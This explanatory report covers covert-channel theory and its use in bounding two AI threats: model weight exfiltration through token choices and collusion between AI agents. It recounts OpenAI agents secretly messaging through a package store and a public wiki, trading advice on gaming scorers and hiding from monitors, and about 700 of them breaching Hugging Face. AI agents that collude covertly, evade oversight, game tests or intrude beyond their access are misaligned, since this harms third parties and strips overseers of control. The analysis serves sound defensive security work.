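# Bounding covert channels: model weight theft and AI collusion

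## Covert channels and the two threats

A covert channel is a path by which a program passes on information in violation of a system's security rules. The path may be something that nobody designed for communication, such as an error message, a file name or the exact moment at which a program uses the processor. People who built computers for government secrets in the 1970s and 1980s found that they could seldom remove every such path, so they learned to estimate how much data each one could carry and decide how much leakage to accept. Researchers now apply similar reasoning to two problems in AI. One is the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The other is collusion between AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks for somebody and exchange messages with other programs.

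### The confinement problem

The idea goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which imagines a customer running a program, called the service, that belongs to someone else. A tax calculator, for example, must see the customer's income, but the customer does not want the program's owner to learn it. The confinement problem is how to run such a program while ensuring that it cannot pass the customer's data to its owner. Lampson observed that wrong results give the customer evidence for a complaint, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

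The service could leak a customer's data by storing it until its owner next calls the service, writing it into one of the owner's files, or sending the owner a message. An operating system can block these leaks. A leak through the bill is harder to stop, because the owner must receive a copy and the service can choose an amount that encodes some of the data. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would limit this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Eliminating it requires a different arrangement, in which the customer calculates the bill from published prices and the service can only accept or refuse the job. He compared this to the purchase orders that industrial firms use.

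In Lampson's last example, the service varies how heavily it uses the machine, and a program running at the same time detects the resulting changes in speed. The signal is faint and noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get the message through as long as the effect is not zero. To prevent this, the operating system would have to make the program's visible behaviour follow a pattern the customer had set in advance, by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. This can waste a lot of machine time, so for customers willing to accept some leakage, he mentioned bounding the channel's capacity instead. Evaluators of secure computers later built much of their practice on that option.

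### What counts as a covert channel

Lampson used the word "covert" narrowly, for channels that nobody intended for information transfer at all, such as the load on the machine. He classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel and shared files as "storage". Evaluators use a broader meaning from the US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (TCSEC), which appeared in 1983 and which the department adopted in revised form in 1985. The TCSEC defines a covert channel as any communication channel through which a process (a running program) can transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the National Computer Security Center, the body responsible for the criteria, explains how to apply this definition.

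Whether a channel is covert therefore depends on the security policy. The TCSEC assumes a mandatory policy, in which the system labels programs and files with levels such as "secret" and "unclassified", and information may not flow from a higher level to a lower one, whatever individual users want. Gligor argues that covert channels matter only under mandatory policies. Where users decide for themselves whom to share files with, a malicious program acting in a user's name can share the files openly, so it does not need a covert channel. He also shows that the same path can be covert under one policy and permitted under another. For example, a message from a lower level to a higher one breaks a policy that forbids the two programs to communicate at all, but not one that forbids only downward messages. The same must be true of AI agents, because their signals can count as covert only relative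 to rules about what the agents may tell each other.

The TCSEC divides covert channels into two types. In a storage channel, the sender changes something stored and the receiver reads it, each directly or indirectly. Gligor's example uses Unix directories. A secret-level program can place files in a directory whose contents an unclassified program may not see. The unclassified program can still try to delete the directory, and Unix refuses to delete a directory that has anything in it. The result therefore reveals whether the secret-level program has left a file there. This passes one bit to the unclassified program, although it never opened a secret file. Designers could close the channel by letting users delete non-empty directories, as an earlier system called Multics did, but existing Unix programs may depend on the refusal.

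In a timing channel, the sender varies its use of some resource, and the receiver measures the effect on response times. The standard example is processor scheduling, in which programs take short turns on a shared processor. The sender and receiver can agree on a series of moments, and at each one the sender runs to signal a 1 or stays idle to signal a 0. The receiver can tell which happened because it cannot run while the sender is running. Other programs competing for the processor will garble some of the bits. Changing the operating system's rules cannot remove such a channel as long as the two programs share the hardware.

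Gligor concedes that the two types are not fundamentally different in theory, and he keeps the distinction only to match the TCSEC. The terms are still in official use. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *covert storage channel* in almost the same way, as writing to a storage location and later reading from it.

A system can leak information even when its access controls work correctly. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a meeting about a secure operating-system kernel at the research organisation MITRE. He had just proved mathematically that the kernel obeyed its access rules. The kernel's designer then explained that a program at a high security level could still signal to one at a lower level by using up the disk quota, which the lower-level program could detect.

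A side channel, like a covert channel, leaks information through a system's timing or physical behaviour, but it has no willing sender. *Survey of Microarchitectural Side and Covert Channels, Attacks, and Defenses* (Szefer, 2018) gives the example of encryption software that runs different instructions depending on the bits of a secret key. Multiplication takes a processor longer than addition, so an onlooker who times the software can learn something about the key, though its developers never meant to reveal it. Lecturers at the University of Washington (2021) teach that the two kinds of channel can use the same mechanism and differ in intent. This difference also affects measurement, because a side channel leaks whatever the victim's behaviour happens to reveal, whereas a covert sender can choose the most efficient code available, and an evaluator has to assume that it will.

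The other related concept is information hiding, which includes steganography, the hiding of a message inside content that looks ordinary. According to Millen, the parties to a covert channel have no permission to communicate, while the parties to information hiding may communicate about certain things but smuggle in something extra. Lampson's bill is an example of information hiding. Most of the AI cases below are too, since a model's answers and an agent's messages are outputs that somebody wants. They still fit the TCSEC definition of a covert channel, because the smuggled part breaks the policy even when the rest of the conversation does not.

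### Bits, entropy and capacity

Evaluators measure how bad a covert channel is in bits, a unit they took from the mathematician Claude Shannon, whose 1948 paper founded information theory. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Nautilus' *How Shannon Entropy Imposes Fundamental Limits on Communication* (2022) illustrates the idea with someone who flips a coin twice and reports the result. If the coin has heads on both sides, the listener already knows the result, so the report needs zero bits. Two flips of a fair coin have four equally likely results, so the report needs two bits, one for each flip.

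Entropy extends this to lopsided cases. For a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defines it as

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy per flip. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 bits, because the result is easy to predict. For covert channels, entropy measures how much information a sender can hide. A program that can pick freely among 32 equally acceptable outputs can convey five bits with each pick, since 2⁵ = 32, while a program whose output is fully determined in advance can't hide anything.

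Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information without error. A noiseless channel that sends *n* symbols a second, each chosen from 32, has a capacity of 5*n* bits a second. Noise lowers the rate by more than the number of errors. Shannon considers a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, of which one in a hundred arrives wrong. Its rate is less than the 990 bits a second left after subtracting the ten errors, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. Shannon also considers a line so noisy that its output has nothing to do with its input. About half the digits would still match by chance, so subtracting the errors would give 500 bits a second for a line that carries no information.

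The right correction is the uncertainty that remains once the signal has arrived. In Shannon's example this is the entropy of the 99-to-1 coin again, 0.081 bits per digit or 81 bits a second, which leaves 919. The general formula is

information received = H(sent) − H(sent, given what arrived).

This difference is the mutual information between the channel's input and output, and capacity is its largest value over all the ways a sender could use the channel. Shannon proved that coding can make errors arbitrarily rare at rates up to capacity, but not at higher rates.

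The theorem implies that a defender who adds noise to a channel slows it down without closing it, as Lampson had noted about system load. It also implies that a correctly calculated capacity limits every sender, including one far cleverer than the evaluator. But the calculation depends on an accurate description of the channel. If the evaluator has overlooked something that the sender can vary, the theorem gives no protection.

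Older security texts use "bandwidth" for this rate. Strictly, bandwidth is a property of analogue signals and is measured in hertz. It limits how much data a signal can carry, and security authors came to use the word for the data rate itself. Millen remarks drily that the misnomer gives some indication of how rigorous the estimates were, and Gligor admits to "an abuse of terminology".

Covert channels are laborious to exploit, since an attacker must plant a program, have it find the valuable data and then leak that data slowly to an accomplice. Millen writes that the question of whether anybody actually used them went unanswered for years because the subject was so sensitive, until Bob Morris, a veteran of US government computer security, answered "yes" at a workshop.

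### Stealing the weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies a thief who has taken control of an inference server, a machine that holds the weights and produces the model's answers. A thief could also steal backups or break into the developer's offices, but inference servers are especially difficult to protect because the company cannot disconnect them from the outside world. They have to send answers to paying customers, and hundreds of gigabytes may flow in and out of a data centre every day.

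The sender here is the software on the captured server. The receiver is whoever collects the answers outside, perhaps an accomplice with an ordinary customer account. The policy they break is that the weights must stay inside the cluster. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at many points several tokens would do equally well. The captured server can encode the stolen data in which one it picks. Rinberg and colleagues note that the best steganographic schemes can hide almost as many bits as the text has entropy. This channel can therefore carry much more than the bill in Lampson's example. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, accept that a company can monitor the channel and limit its rate but cannot close it, because a server must return tokens to be useful.

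What helps the defender is the size of the file. Rinberg and colleagues take as an illustration a model of one terabyte, which is eight trillion bits. A thief who could fill 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic with nothing but weights would finish in about a day. Over a channel of one bit per second, the same theft would take some 250,000 years. Real cases would fall between these extremes, and Rinberg and colleagues sort them by how long the theft takes:

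- A fast theft is over before any person can step in. A thief might, for instance, capture 10,000 servers and have each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights.
- An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives security staff a chance to notice and respond.
- A slow theft takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth having.

A defence aims to push the thief towards slower rates. This gives less protection to anything small that the server also holds. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that a rate low enough to hamper the theft of a whole model can still let short secrets out.

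### Agents that signal to each other

AI agents collude when they coordinate in ways that the people responsible for them have not allowed. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes collusion using Lampson's three parties, with learning agents in place of the service and its owner. The service agent works with the customer's confidential records. The owner agent may see the bill but not the records. The customer can check that the bill is roughly plausible but cannot verify every digit, so the service agent can signal to the owner agent through small changes in the amount.

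In AI collusion, the sender is an agent with legitimate access to confidential information, and the receiver is another agent that legitimately gets the sender's routine output. They break a rule about content, either that the receiver must not learn the confidential facts or that the two must not coordinate on some matter. They can do this without breaking into a machine or moving much data. Schroeder de Witt argues that one bit may be enough to do most of the harm, because the secret can be a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a person is likely to default on a loan or belongs to a protected category. His paper does not test this with experiments.

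The two threats thus require very different bounds on channel capacity. At one bit per second, leaking the terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years, but sending the loan verdict would take only a second.

### Three questions

Under the National Computer Security Center's guide, an analyst must identify the covert channels, determine the highest rate each can reach, handle them under a clear policy, and produce evidence that this has been done. The quality of that evidence depends on the answers to three questions, which must be answered in order.

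1. Which channels exist? An analyst cannot measure a channel that nobody has noticed.
2. How fast can each one carry data, given the best code that a sender could devise?
3. What rate is tolerable? For weights, that depends on the size of the file and on how long the model stays valuable. For colluding agents, it depends on what a single bit could give away.

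## Finding the channels in a system

Until the early 1980s, analysts mostly found covert channels by knowing a system well and thinking of ways to abuse it. In *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), Kemmerer objected that such searches gave little assurance of finding every channel. He and others developed methods that a second analyst could repeat and check.

Gligor represents a covert channel as a variable together with the operations that can change it and those that can reveal its value. The variable is inside the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. Ordinary programs can affect it only by calling the operations. In the earlier Unix example, the variable is whether the directory is empty. Creating a file in the directory changes it, and trying to delete the directory reveals it. To search systematically, the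 analyst lists every such variable with its operations. The list also shows where in the code designers could later add delays or record-keeping.

The methods for compiling this list are still taught. UC Davis' course *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) covers the shared resource matrix, information-flow analysis and noninterference, along with a technique called covert flow trees.

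### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's method starts with a list of everything that more than one program can read or change. The analyst breaks each shared resource down into attributes, because two programs may have access to different aspects of it. For example, one may be able to tell only whether a file is locked, and another only how large it is. The analyst then makes a table with the attributes along one side and the system's operations along the other. For each pair, the analyst enters R if the operation reads the attribute and M if the operation modifies it.

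An analyst can fill in the entries from any available description of the system. In an English description, "if" usually indicates a read, and "set" or "replace" usually indicates a modification. In code, an assignment modifies the variable on its left and reads those on its right. A condition reads every variable it tests, even if it copies none of them.

The next step adds indirect reads. Suppose logging in reads the password file and updates a record of active users, and a second operation reads that record. The second operation never opens the password file, but its result may depend on the file's contents. The analyst therefore adds an R for the password file to the second operation, and repeats this across the table until there is nothing left to add. This step is mechanical, and Kemmerer published a program for it.

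Kemmerer illustrates the method with a toy system in which a program must open a file before reading it and lock it before writing to it. No program can lock a file that another has open, or open a file that another has locked. Read and write permissions are separate. The table below covers five of the system's eight operations and two of its attributes. Brackets mark the indirect reads, and the letter after each dash is Kemmerer's conclusion about that entry.

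| Operation | Which programs have the file open | Whether the file is locked |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the file | (R) – N | R – S |
| Open the file | R, M – N | R – L |
| Lock the file | R – P | R, M – P |
| Ask whether it is locked | (R) – N | R – P |
| Ask whether it is open | R – P | (R) – N |

The result of checking whether a file is locked depends indirectly on which programs had the file open. The check does not read that information, but the lock operation reads it before changing the locked status. The bracketed R in the fourth row marks this indirect dependence.

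An attribute can support a storage channel only if one program can change it and another can detect the change, so the analyst can discard any attribute that lacks either an R or an M. Both attributes here have both. The analyst then considers what a program could learn through each operation, and gives it one of four labels:

- **L** means that the two programs already have a legal way to communicate. Only a program with permission to write to the file can lock it, and only one with permission to read it can open it, so they could simply use the file.
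- **N** means that the operation reveals nothing useful. A program that opens a file joins the list of those using it, but does not find out who else is on the list.
- **S** means that sender and receiver are the same program. Only the program that locked a file can write to it, so it learns about its own action.
- **P** means that there is a potential covert channel.

Two programs can communicate through an operation that locks a file, even when file permissions prevent the sender from passing a message through the file's contents. The sender can read the file but not write to it, and the receiver can write to it but not read it. The sender opens the file to signal a 1 and leaves it closed to signal a 0. The receiver then tries to lock the file, which works only if the sender has left it closed. Kemmerer's lock operation does not report whether it succeeded, so the receiver checks separately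 whether the file is locked. The pair can send data quickly by using many files.

The two programs also need a way to start the exchange and keep their steps in order, which the table does not provide. Kemmerer writes that finding a workable scenario "requires imagination and insight into the system being analyzed", so even a systematic search depends in the end on the analyst's judgement.

Sources disagree about whether the matrix can find timing channels. Kemmerer presents it as a method for both storage and timing channels. He adds a clock to the toy system, along with an operation that lets a program give up the processor early. One program can then signal by varying how long another waits for the processor, much as in the earlier scheduling example. UT Austin's *Detecting Covert Channels* teaches that the method works for storage channels but not for timing channels. Gligor says the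 matrix applies to timing channels in principle but gives no specific help in finding them. Kemmerer's own example supports Gligor's view. The matrix shows that programs can change which of them is running, but the analyst has to think of measuring the delay.

Kemmerer and his colleagues applied the method to a real design, a secure network front end. They found several storage and timing channels, the fastest of which could carry 5,000 bits per second in the worst case, and redesigned the system to block the channels or slow them down.

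### Information-flow analysis

An analyst can follow information through the text of a program or specification one statement at a time, instead of asking what each operation can do. A statement that copies *b* into *a* moves information from *b* to *a*. A conditional statement can move information without copying a value. If a program sets *w* to one value when *v* equals 5 and to a different value otherwise, anyone who sees *w* can learn whether *v* equals 5.

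The analyst assigns a security level to each variable and adopts a rule such as "information may flow from *x* to *y* only if the level of *y* is at least as high as the level of *x*". Each statement then produces a formula. Copying *b* into *a*, for instance, requires that

level(*a*) ≥ level(*b*).

The analyst combines the formulas along each path through the program and tries to prove them, usually with theorem-proving software. A formula that the analyst cannot prove indicates a possible covert channel.

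This technique is fairly easy to automate, and it misses no flow that leads to a covert channel in the text under analysis. But it produces many false alarms. Analysts who applied it to SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, could not prove 68 formulas. According to Gligor, only 14 of these corresponded to covert channels. He also reports that a similar tool flagged 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and 116 of them were false alarms.

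Many of these errors arise because the variables that carry covert signals do not have a fixed security level. An operating system's internal tables serve secret and unclassified programs in turn, so the proper level of an entry depends on which program is using it. Gligor gives an example from Secure Xenix, a security-enhanced version of Unix. An operation that sets up message queues both changes a status field and returns a value that depends on it, and the prover cannot show that the security levels permit this flow. But the code checks the caller's permissions before it changes the field and again before it reveals anything, so the forbidden flow that the analysis flags can never happen when the system runs.

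Kemmerer's matrix avoids this kind of false alarm because the analyst does not need to assign levels to internal variables. However, the analyst must examine by hand some candidates that flow analysis would have eliminated automatically.

A 1990 refinement combines the two approaches. The analyst works out from the source code which operations can change or reveal each variable, and applies the security rules only after establishing whose data passes through. This removes many false alarms and shows exactly where to insert delays or checks. Applying it to Secure Xenix by hand took two programmer-years of skilled work, and Gligor concluded that real systems would need extensive automation.

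### Noninterference

Both of these methods depend on tracking variables. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition of secure separation based only on a system's inputs and outputs. Gligor's guide applies this definition to covert channels by treating the trusted computing base as an abstract machine that receives requests from programs and returns replies. Program X does not interfere with program Y if Y always gets the same replies it would have gotten had X made no requests.

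To state this precisely, let *w* be any sequence of requests to the machine that ends with a request from Y. Write Y(*w*) for the reply that Y receives to that last request. Write *w*/X for the same sequence with all of X's requests deleted. Then X is noninterfering with Y if, for every such sequence,

Y(*w*) = Y(*w*/X).

The Unix directory fails this test. If X, the secret-level program, places a file in the directory and Y, the unclassified program, then tries to delete the directory, the system refuses. With X's request removed from the history, Y's attempt succeeds. The two replies differ, so X can signal to Y. The test exposes the channel even though nobody listed "is the directory empty?" as an attribute.

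The definition covers whole histories because the effect of X's request might not become visible to Y until much later. Nobody can check every possible history, but Goguen and Meseguer proved in 1984 that checking single steps is enough. Their "unwinding theorem" groups the machine states that Y could never tell apart, now or through any later requests. X is noninterfering with Y exactly when each of X's requests leaves the machine in the same group. Gligor compares this to a blind spot. Y may see variables at or below its own security level, and everything X does must take place where Y cannot see. X acts outside the blind spot when it puts a file in the empty directory, because Y could delete the directory before and now cannot.

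In practice, the analyst gives each variable a level and proves three things: that hidden variables never affect visible ones, that Y's replies depend only on what Y may see, and that requests from a higher level never change what Y may see. A successful proof rules out every channel from X to Y in the model, and the method produces no false illegal flows. This is much stronger than an empty list of candidates, but harder to obtain. The method needs a formal specification or the source code. Gligor thought applying it by hand to a large system might be impractical, and there were no tools for it in 1993. He calls the method "optimistic" because the analyst sets out to prove that there is no interference. It therefore suits components that share very little, and is less useful for the core of an operating system, where programs share many variables.

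Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and the shared resource matrix to a high-level design for the Secure Ada Target, a Honeywell computer, and compared the strengths and weaknesses of the two methods. Analysts later used noninterference to find covert channels in the Target's successor, LOCK.

Whether a system satisfies noninterference depends on how its model defines a reply. In the guide's version, replies are things like data, error messages and acknowledgements. If Y's reply has the same content but arrives later because X was busy, the condition holds even though the timing channel remains. The analyst has to include time in the model to find that channel.

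### Potential channels and real ones

Any search of a specification or program produces a list of potential channels, some of which are unusable. In Unix, for example, the operations for reading and writing files share an internal function. An analysis of that function finds flows that occur only in writing mode, which the read operation can never trigger. To show that a channel is real, the analyst must find a sequence of operations that passes a signal on the running system.

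Whether an operation can carry a signal can depend on the details of what it changes. Secure Xenix keeps a table of open files, and a sender can signal by filling it up, because a receiver that then tries to open another file will fail. Starting a new process also changes the table, but it only increases a count in an existing entry and takes up no new space, so the receiver cannot detect the change. Similarly, the operation that creates a file reduces the number of free file records only if the file does not already exist. An analyst who overlooked such conditions would list channels that cannot work, or measure a channel's speed using the wrong operations.

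Gligor says that analysts have to do this sorting by hand, but that it is manageable because a system typically has far fewer potential channels than information flows. A working scenario proves that a channel is real, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the channel is unusable, since the analyst may not have thought of the right sequence.

### Why no search is complete

A more serious problem is a channel that never reaches the list. Gligor reports a comparison that shows how easily this can happen. Analysts used the reference manuals to build a shared resource matrix for three internal variables of the Xenix file system, then ran an automated tool on the Secure Xenix source code for the same variables. The matrix built from the manuals missed about half the relevant operations for one variable and about a third for another. More than half of the entries for the operations it did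 include were incomplete. The manuals had left out details that the matrix method needed.

A formal specification is more detailed than a manual, but it also leaves things out. When analysts compared the specification of SCOMP with its code, they found that a significant amount of the code was missing from the specification, including code for debugging, performance monitoring and auditing, which the designers had considered irrelevant to the security policy. Any of this code could contain variables that programs might use to signal. Gligor judged guarantees that analysts had found every storage channel to be "questionable at best" unless there was a formal way to match specifications to code.

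Source code is better still, since searching it could in principle find every storage channel except those caused by hardware. Kemmerer's toy system shows why the level of detail matters. In the English description, opening a file gives a program no information about which other programs have it open. But in a real implementation, the list of programs using the file has a maximum length. Once the list is full, the next attempt to open the file produces an error, which creates a new channel. A complete analysis would also have to include the processor, which has its own shared resources.

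Kemmerer claimed only that his method increases the assurance that an analyst has found all the channels, without guaranteeing it. The same caution applies to every method here. Flow analysis and noninterference can support proofs, but those proofs are about a description of the system and do not cover anything the description omits.

Because developers could not prove that they had found every channel, the official criteria, the TCSEC, set requirements for how they searched. The criteria required a "thorough search" for storage channels in class B2 systems, extended the search to timing channels in class B3, and required formal methods in the highest class, A1. Gligor advised evaluators to reject undocumented, ad hoc searches because the evaluators could not repeat them on test cases of their own choosing.

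### A message board in a package store

In 2026 AI agents at OpenAI exchanged tens of thousands of messages through Artifactory, an internal package store that the company had provided so that agents could download the extra software many tasks require. OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that restrict what code can do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company let some agents work together through an official tool but meant most of them to remain isolated from one another.

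On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the notes eventually grew into a message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login so that they could fetch packages. This login also let them leave files for one another, so they could write and read the notes without exploiting a security flaw.

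In Kemmerer's terms, the contents of the store were a shared attribute. One agent could modify it by adding a file, and another could read it by looking at the files. Because OpenAI had not authorised these agents to communicate, this was a storage channel under the official criteria, even though the store was a legitimate service. A matrix that included the store would have had an R and an M in the same row.

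Kemmerer assumed that the sender and receiver collude, but agents can begin communicating without agreeing to beforehand. OpenAI found rare cases in training where agents began communicating through a shared system after one of them had left a note there, often as memory for itself or to test how the system worked. Other agents found the note and inferred that they were not alone. So an analyst cannot dismiss a potential channel just because the agents have had no chance to agree on a code.

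OpenAI had several chances to identify the channel. One of its internal teams saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert worked out that agents in a cybersecurity test were using the store as an improvised message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. After heavy agent activity caused the store to fail on 4 July, the company investigated, took the store offline and rebuilt it. It also withdrew the shared login from new tasks and restricted the kinds of requests that agents could make. Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board and its significance.

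Accounts differ on whether OpenAI removed the board deliberately. In early August, Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported, based on explanations from OpenAI executives, that the company had discovered the messages in early July and revoked the agents' ability to post them. Later in August, OpenAI wrote that clearing the board was a side effect of rebuilding the store. The later account is more credible because it is more detailed and less flattering to the company. If it is right, OpenAI erased the messages without setting out to close the channel.

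The board returned on 8 July. Instead of putting messages in files, agents now created directories whose names were the messages. This case shows why Kemmerer lists attributes and not just resources. File contents and directory names are different attributes of the same store, and restricting one does not restrict the other. The directory names could also carry far more than the one bit in Gligor's example, which depended on whether a directory was empty.

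From 11 to 13 July, agents using the board broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received unsolvable test problems. They were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

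Almost all of the directory names that the agents used as messages began with "zz", followed by compressed but readable English, and were not disguised as innocent-looking text. Agents also shared files by breaking them into encoded fragments, which account for most of the 1.2 million "zz" entries that the investigators received. Once OpenAI knew about the convention, it could find these entries among some 20 million with a simple text search. The main failure was therefore that nobody had listed the store beforehand as a path between agents. The failure was made worse because those who noticed agents using the store did not get the news to the people who could have acted on it.

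A noninterference test might have revealed the channel before any agent wrote a note. The test checks whether one agent's view of the store would stay the same without another agent's requests. The store would have failed because it kept copies of what agents had fetched, and Wijk and colleagues describe an agent noticing traces of other users' requests there. This failure would not have shown that agents would exploit the channel, but it would have shown that the store lacked the isolation OpenAI intended. OpenAI first disabled 311 of the store's repositories that agents had used for messages, and eventually eliminated the channel by removing the store from the environment.

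Even the investigators could not establish a complete list of channels. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had also communicated through other parts of the store, an outside file-sharing service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the store, which the investigators thought plausible but did not check carefully. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the main board. This is good evidence about a known channel, but investigators cannot use the same method on channels they have not found.

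Their findings have other limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, and had to rely on one of OpenAI's own models to read most of the material. They expect that the model made some errors they did not catch. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. These limits make the finer details of the agents' behaviour less certain, but they cast little doubt on the existence of the board, which OpenAI describes in its own reports.

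### A public wiki

A list of every shared resource inside OpenAI would have missed another message board its agents used, because it was on an outside website. In September 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site about programming that anyone can edit. They used its pages to exchange advice on cheating in tests, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

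Reuters first reported the incident. Much of the detail comes from the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers who attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. They linked the agents to OpenAI partly because about half of the accounts had names that referred to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Account names alone are weak evidence, since anyone can choose one. The researchers also observed that the activity stopped abruptly after people or systems connected with OpenAI visited the wiki, which they took as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI confirmed the incident after the Reuters report, which establishes that the agents were OpenAI's but not the exact number of edits.

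OpenAI called the episode misalignment, meaning that the agents had failed to follow human intentions, and likened it to cases it had already disclosed. It argued that the AI industry has no standard for reporting such incidents and said it was developing its own framework. It did not say when it had learned about the wiki. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff.

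The wiki was the simplest kind of storage channel. It was not part of OpenAI's systems or the agents' tasks, so any analysis of the company's own software would have missed it. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, an agent posted directions to a backup page. For agents with internet access, the list of shared resources has to include every site they can modify.

No analyst can list all of those, so OpenAI now also looks for signs of unauthorised communication in the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. This doesn't require knowing in advance which resource the agents will use. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs this way, but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it concluded that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before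 the breach. However, the method depends on the reasoning being informative, and Nolan reports that OpenAI found that the chain of thought of its next model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

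## Calculating how fast a channel can carry data

Once developers had a list of channels, the TCSEC required them to determine the maximum rate of each one, either by measuring it or by making an engineering estimate. Gligor's guide gives two ways to do this. The more rigorous one, which Jonathan Millen published in 1989, counts the different messages a sender could get through in a given time.

### Counting messages

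On a noiseless channel, the receiver always gets exactly what the sender sent, so the only limit is the number of different messages that fit into the available time. Let N(t) be the number of messages that take exactly time t to send. Choosing one of them conveys up to log₂ N(t) bits, so the capacity over a long period is

C = lim log₂ N(t) / t, as t → ∞.

Millen's simplest example is a timing channel, which Moskowitz and Miller later used as the starting point for *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel* (1992). The receiver repeatedly queries the system, and the sender either leaves each reply alone or delays it. A reply after one tick (one unit of time) means 0, and a reply after two ticks means 1. Three messages take exactly three ticks (000, 01 and 10), so N(3) = 3.

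Listing messages soon becomes impractical, but there is a shortcut. Every message begins either with a 0, which leaves t − 1 ticks for the rest, or with a 1, which leaves t − 2. Therefore

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

This rule produces the Fibonacci numbers, which eventually grow by a nearly constant factor *x* at each step. Substituting N(t) = A*x*ᵗ into the rule gives 1 = *x*⁻¹ + *x*⁻², whose positive solution is *x* = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The capacity is log₂ *x*, about 0.694 bits per tick.

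A sender who used 0s and 1s equally often would need an average of 1.5 ticks per bit, or 0.667 bits per tick. The best code uses the quicker 0 about 62% of the time. Each symbol then carries slightly less information, but the average time per symbol falls by a larger proportion, so the sender transmits more bits per tick.

In many real channels, the time needed to send a bit also depends on the bit before it. For instance, if the sender signals a 1 by filling a table, a second 1 in a row takes no extra work because the table is already full. Millen's method accounts for this by treating the channel as a set of states, where each transition between states sends one bit and takes a known time. Gligor says two states are enough for most channels, because the state usually depends only on the last bit sent.

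Call the states P and Q. Staying in P takes time *a*, moving from P to Q takes *b*, moving from Q to P takes *c*, and staying in Q takes *d*. The same reasoning about the first bit now gives one equation for each starting state:

N_P(t) = N_P(t − *a*) + N_Q(t − *b*)

N_Q(t) = N_P(t − *c*) + N_Q(t − *d*)

Suppose again that both counts grow by the same factor, so that N_P(t) = A*x*ᵗ and N_Q(t) = B*x*ᵗ. Substituting and rearranging gives

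A(1 − *x*^−*a*) = B*x*^−*b* and B(1 − *x*^−*d*) = A*x*^−*c*.

Multiplying these two equations together cancels A and B:

(1 − *x*^−*a*)(1 − *x*^−*d*) = *x*^−(*b* + *c*).

The largest solution for *x* gives the capacity, C = log₂ *x*. A channel with more states produces more equations, but the method is the same.

### A worked example

Gligor applies the method to Secure Xenix running on an IBM PS/2 Model 80, a personal computer. Unix systems describe each file in a record called an inode and keep the inodes of files in use in a table of limited size. Like the table of open files, this table can carry a signal. A full table means 1 and a free space means 0, and the receiver finds out which by trying to open a file.

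Opening a file takes 12 milliseconds whether or not it succeeds, and closing one takes 0.2. Switching the processor from one program to another takes 3 milliseconds, and each bit needs two switches, one to the receiver and one back. These figures give the times of the four transitions:

| Table before | Bit sent | Sender's action | Receiver's action | Time, including switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
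| Full | 1 | None | Tries to open a file and fails | 18 ms |
| Full | 0 | Closes a file | Opens a file, then closes it | 18.4 ms |
| Not full | 0 | None | Opens a file, then closes it | 18.2 ms |
| Not full | 1 | Opens a file | Tries to open a file and fails | 30 ms |

After reading a 0, the receiver closes its file so that the table has a free space for the next bit. The analyst has to count the time this reset takes as well as the time spent sending and reading.

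With "full" as state P, *a* = 18, *b* = 18.4, *c* = 30 and *d* = 18.2. The equation becomes

(1 − *x*^−18)(1 − *x*^−18.2) = *x*^−48.4.

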